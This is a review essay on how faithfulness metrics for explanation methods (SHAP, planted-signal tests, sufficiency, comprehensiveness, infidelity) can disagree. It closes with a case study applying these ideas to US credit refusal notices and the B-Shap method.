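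Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the metrics' scores across images. For SHAP, the scores from removing the most relevant pixels first and from removing the least relevant first correlated at 0.77. A large fall in the class score is good in the first case and bad in the second. Unless they reversed one of the signs, which they don't mention, the positive correlation means that heatmaps that do well under one order tend to do badly under the other. This could happen if some images lose their class score easily whichever pixels are removed. The correlation between the single-pixel metric and the most-relevant-first order ranged from 0.00 to 0.34.

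Tomsett and colleagues studied one network and describe their results as an illustration rather than a general finding. Reliability is only a minimum requirement, since a metric that wrongly ranked the edge detector first every time would be perfectly reliable. This limit applies to studies that try to raise alpha, such as *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023), which does so by changing how the classifier is trained.

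Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, combine reliability tests with partly known answers. They arrange four photographs in a grid, two of them from the target class, and check whether the attribution falls on those two. This assumes that the other photographs contain no evidence for the target class. The assumption would fail if, for example, the classifier recognised cows by grass and one of the other photographs showed a horse in a field.

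*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), which Sun includes as a chapter, tests whether metrics for language models agree by training models to score better on them. It covers three models, two datasets and six metrics for written reasoning. Contextual metrics involve altering the reasoning and observing the answer, while parametric metrics involve altering the knowledge stored in the model. If the contextual metrics all measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others, but it didn't always. Training on parametric metrics improved scores on both types more consistently. That makes them a better training target, but it doesn't show that they are correct, because the right explanations were still unknown.

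### From planted signals to ordinary reasoning

A model may not use a planted signal in the way the tester expects. Suppose "popcorn" and "cinema" always appear together in the training reviews, and the tester relabels every review that contains "popcorn". The model could learn to rely on "cinema" instead. Its predictions would be the same either way, so checking them would not reveal which word it uses, and a faithful highlight of "cinema" would count as a mistake. Similarly, a model might recognise a watermark by one corner, and an attribution that correctly highlighted only that corner would have low trigger recall.

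Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, reply that the test can still compare explanation methods fairly if it uses many planted signals. They choose two words at random, relabel the training reviews that contain both, and train a classifier. Only when the classifier follows the new rule at least 90% of the time do they count how often each method ranks the two words near the top. They repeat this with new words and average the results.

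They support this with a calculation. If two methods each choose at random between a planted word and its perfect substitute, there is a 25% chance that the first misses the planted word while the second finds it. The chance that this happens in all n runs is 1/4ⁿ, or about 0.1% for the five runs they used with each classifier and dataset. But a method can lose overall without losing every run. Under the same assumptions, the first method finishes behind the second 38% of the time after five runs, though both are equally good.

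Averaging over more runs would reduce the role of luck, but it wouldn't always distinguish a faithful method from a random one. If the model relies on each of the two words half the time, a perfectly faithful method will name the planted word in half the runs, and so will a method that chooses between the two words by tossing a coin. Both methods then get the same average score, as Sippy and colleagues intended, even though only one is faithful.

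Substitutes may be less of a problem in practice. Sippy and colleagues also trained logistic regressions and decision trees, whose reasoning can be read directly, and the planted words were always the most important features. This suggests models usually learn the simple rule when there is one, though it can't confirm that neural networks do.

The objection that planted signals are simpler than ordinary reasoning is harder to answer. Sippy and colleagues found no significant differences between explanation methods when they planted a single word, so they planted two. Before their main study, Tomsett and colleagues tried artificial images with known explanations, but these required very simple models, and the results did not predict those for more complex models.

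Of Zaman and Srivastava's four tasks, the questions that require several facts are the closest to ordinary reasoning. No metric did significantly better than chance on them with the two main models. The task had only 200 questions, so a metric needed a diagnosticity of about 57% to count as better than chance, and a small real advantage could have gone unnoticed. Paraphrasing reached 61.5% on this task with a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen. With the same model, paraphrasing's score rose to 93.6% on counting but fell to 39.6% on analogies, so a larger model does not make the metric reliable across tasks.

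## When metrics rank explanations in opposite orders: loan refusal notices

Two faithfulness metrics can favour opposite explanations even when the model is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a model uses three features, a, b and c, and gives these scores:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| a, b and c | 1.0 |
| a only | 0.9 |
| b only | 0.2 |
| a and c | 0.9 |
| b and c | 1.0 |

One explanation highlights feature a, and another highlights feature b. Keeping only a lowers the score by 0.1, while keeping only b lowers it by 0.8, so a ranks higher on sufficiency. Removing a doesn't lower the score, while removing b lowers it by 0.1, so b ranks higher on comprehensiveness. Both rankings are correct. Feature a is nearly enough on its own, but it isn't needed because b and c together produce the full score.

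### Three choices in every metric

Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness metric down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The table shows three of the eight metrics.

| Metric | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
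|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | only the highlighted features kept | the score stays high | one comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | the highlighted features removed | the score falls | one comparison |
| Infidelity | a chosen range of changes | the attribution predicts the change in score | average squared error |

Infidelity comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*. It treats an attribution φ as a set of predictions about the model's score s. If a tester subtracts a change I from the input x, then

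infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

The term φ·I multiplies each feature's attribution by the change in that feature and adds up the results. The square brackets contain the actual fall in the score. Lower infidelity is better.

The choice of changes can reverse the ranking. In the model above, suppose that a and b together score 1.0 and c alone scores 0.1. The first attribution gives a, b and c the values 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 0.1 and 0. If the tester removes one feature at a time, the second attribution predicts every fall in score correctly, so its infidelity is 0, against 0.27 for the first. If the tester removes two at a time, the first has an infidelity of 0.007 and the second 0.427. Yeh and colleagues show that many existing attribution methods are optimal for infidelity under particular kinds of change. Similarly, Picard and colleagues found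 that the fill value decides which method scores best in a deletion test.

Two metrics can also score the same change in a model's output in opposite directions. PGI, one of the metrics that Barr and colleagues tested, counts any change in the output in the explanation's favour, whether it is a rise or a fall. If altering the highlighted features raises the predicted class's probability from 0.6 to 0.8, PGI's rule adds 0.2 to the explanation's score, while the comprehensiveness rule subtracts 0.2.

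Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can also reverse the rankings given by sufficiency and by comprehensiveness. Their example is a four-feature model with three attributions, each ranked first by a different metric.

The framework excludes retraining tests such as ROAR because it covers only a fixed model's responses to altered inputs. EVAL-X and simulatability seem to fall outside it too, since their scores come from a second model's predictions. The framework therefore does not cover leaks that arise when an evaluator learns to predict from the masks themselves.

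### What an explanation is taken to claim

Shanklin and colleagues argue that all these metrics express one requirement, that an explanation be accurate about the model's behaviour. They consider this requirement incompletely specified because a highlight has no definite meaning until someone decides how to read it. The highlight could mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted words (tested by comprehensiveness) or that those words are enough to support the prediction (tested by sufficiency). A list of scores could be read as predicting the effect of each change, ranking the features or only picking out the top few.

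Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete". They proposed completing it with the causal story that readers infer from an explanation, including the purpose readers see behind each step. One reader might take a highlight as a summary made before the decision and containing everything needed for it, while another might take it as evidence selected afterwards to support a decision based on the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg call a faithful explanation aligned if the model's actual process fits the reader's story.

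One of their examples is a review whose writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. Suppose a selector has learned that "Iran" often appears in negative reviews. It classifies the review as negative because of that word, but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. The highlight correctly shows what the predictor received, yet a reader would wrongly conclude that "disappointed" led to the decision.

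Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether masks alone reveal the decisions of three selector-and-predictor systems. On IMDB film reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, a classifier that saw only the masks predicted one system's decisions with 69.1% accuracy and another's with 54.2%. They acknowledge that these results don't prove the predictors used the masks.

Their remedy is to predict from the full text first, then select words and check that the model makes the same prediction from those words alone. The highlighted words then cannot cause the decision, and they match the reader's expectation of supporting evidence. But "disappointed" could still pass the check, and a reader who wants to know whether the decision had an improper basis would still not learn about "Iran".

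Readers' expectations can also be mistaken. A person refused a loan might assume that fixing the first listed reason guarantees approval. Shanklin and colleagues therefore ask what justifies reading an explanation in a particular way, and look for answers in its form, its purpose and the rules that govern it. They test this approach on the notices that US lenders send when they refuse credit.

### The rules for refusal notices

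Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the text quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* contains several points that affect the choice of metric:

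- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason. There is no fixed number, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The notice need not explain how or why a factor hurt the application. "Length of residence" is enough.
- Lenders may choose their own method. One acceptable method compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who just passed, and names the factors with the largest shortfalls. Another uses the average among all applicants.

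These duties remained in force through the 2026 changes. In April, the CFPB issued a rule that removed liability for policies with unintended discriminatory effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on July 21, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes these amendments and still lists refusal notices among the regulation's topics.

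In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) reports an October lawsuit against those three changes, none of which concerns the notices. It was the second suit over the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

In a 2023 circular about AI, the CFPB told lenders not to rely on its checklist of sample reasons when those reasons did not accurately explain a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues note that the CFPB withdrew the circular in 2025, but the regulation and its official interpretation still require accurate reasons.

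### Choosing the reasons with B-Shap

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, use a method called Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap:

1. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
2. Replace the reference's values with the applicant's, one factor at a time, and record each change in the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of default.
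3. Average each factor's effect over every order of replacement.
4. Name the factors with the largest averages.

This is the Shapley calculation behind SHAP, with the reference profile as the fill value. Nair and colleagues demonstrated it on simulated credit card data, with a lender that refused anyone whose predicted risk of default exceeded 25%. Their reference applicant had a risk of 1.6%. The table gives each factor's share of the gap between the reference applicant and each of two refused applicants.

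| Factor | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Recent credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| Late payments | 0.0% | 75.7% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Credit utilisation | 0.5% | −0.3% |

A notice with two reasons would cite credit history and inquiries for the first applicant, and late payments and credit history for the second. The second applicant's reasons depend on grouping related features. When Nair and colleagues scored the three measures of late payment separately, two of them ranked above credit history, so the notice would have given two versions of the same reason and omitted credit history.

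Shanklin and colleagues show that this selection rule is equivalent to a faithfulness metric. The metric replaces different groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values and correlates the fall in log-odds with the share of the notice's reasons in each group. With the right weights, the best-scoring notice of a given length names the factors with the largest B-Shap contributions. A high score is therefore not independent evidence for the procedure, but expressing the procedure as a metric makes the choices built into it visible.

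### What the legal setting supports

The rule that reasons must concern factors "actually scored" helps settle the dispute over whether Shapley values should be true to the model or to the data. A method that credits unused features because they correlate with used ones could list a factor in the notice that the lender never scored. B-Shap avoids this by giving unused features zero credit.

Shanklin and colleagues also find support for a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and should show applicants where they fell short. The CFPB's first example method uses applicants who just passed, but its second uses all applicants, so the law supports a borderline reference without requiring one.

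The choice of comparison customer can change the main reason given for a refusal. Suppose each missing year of credit history adds 0.2 to the log-odds, and each 10 points of credit utilisation adds 0.5. An applicant has 3 years of history and 70% utilisation. When the applicant is compared with an excellent customer who has 20 years and 40%, history contributes 3.4 and utilisation 1.5. When the comparison is with a borderline customer who has 5 years and 50%, history contributes 0.4 and utilisation 1.0, so utilisation becomes the main reason.

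The reference in the Wells Fargo demonstration was far from the threshold. The first refused applicant was only 0.22 above the cutoff in log-odds, but the procedure divided up the full gap of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference. Most of the explanation therefore concerned the difference between a borderline applicant and an excellent one. Nair and colleagues also allow a reference at the nearest point on the approval boundary, but they warn that this boundary is an estimate and that using a different reference for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

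### What stays open

The CFPB's example methods suit scorecards that add up separate points for each factor. On such a scorecard, the shortfalls in the first method equal the B-Shap contributions averaged over applicants who barely passed. Neither CFPB method shows how to divide an effect that two factors produce together.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. B-Shap splits the joint effect equally, giving history and utilisation 2 each, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either history or utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either late payments or inquiries. If the utilisation figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to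 check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If either a short history or high utilisation triggers the penalty on its own, an applicant with both gains nothing by correcting just one, so neither factor gets any credit. Comprehensiveness fails in the same way when a review contains both "superb" and "magnificent". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice counts against B-Shap's way of splitting joint effects here. They don't supply a replacement rule, and they leave the choice of favourable response and the method of combination to later work.

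*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large contribution from a group of credit card features does not show whether the notice should mention high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. The contributions add up exactly to the gap whichever wording or reference is used, so that property cannot justify the choice of either.

Fixing the number of reasons could also conflict with the rule against omitting a principal reason. With so many choices, a lender could pick the version whose reasons are hardest to contest.

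### Open choices or bad measurements

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, whom Shanklin and colleagues quote, draw a harsher conclusion from the disagreement between metrics. They consider some of the metrics too unreliable for real use in any setting.

That cannot explain the reversal in the three-feature model, where every output is known and both calculations are exact, but it fits other failures well. Soft-NS gave random scores an advantage because they kept more words. It is hard to think of a use for explanations that would justify this advantage, or the high comprehensiveness that random words achieved on a model built to recognise the test.

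Shanklin and colleagues reply that their framework reproduces each metric exactly, so the metrics differ in what they measure, not in how well they measure it. This is not convincing on its own, because a bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high can also be described exactly, as measuring weight plus 2 kg. Their argument that a highlight has no fixed meaning is stronger. They also accept that reliability is a separate question, and that the choice of fill value may depend on purpose in some settings and be a source of measurement error in others.

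B-Shap has both problems. Even with a well-justified reference, switching factors one at a time can create impossible applicants, such as someone with two late accounts in the past six months but none in the past twelve. The model's output for such an applicant may mean little, whatever the notice's purpose. Nair and colleagues avoid this case by switching all the late-payment measures together.
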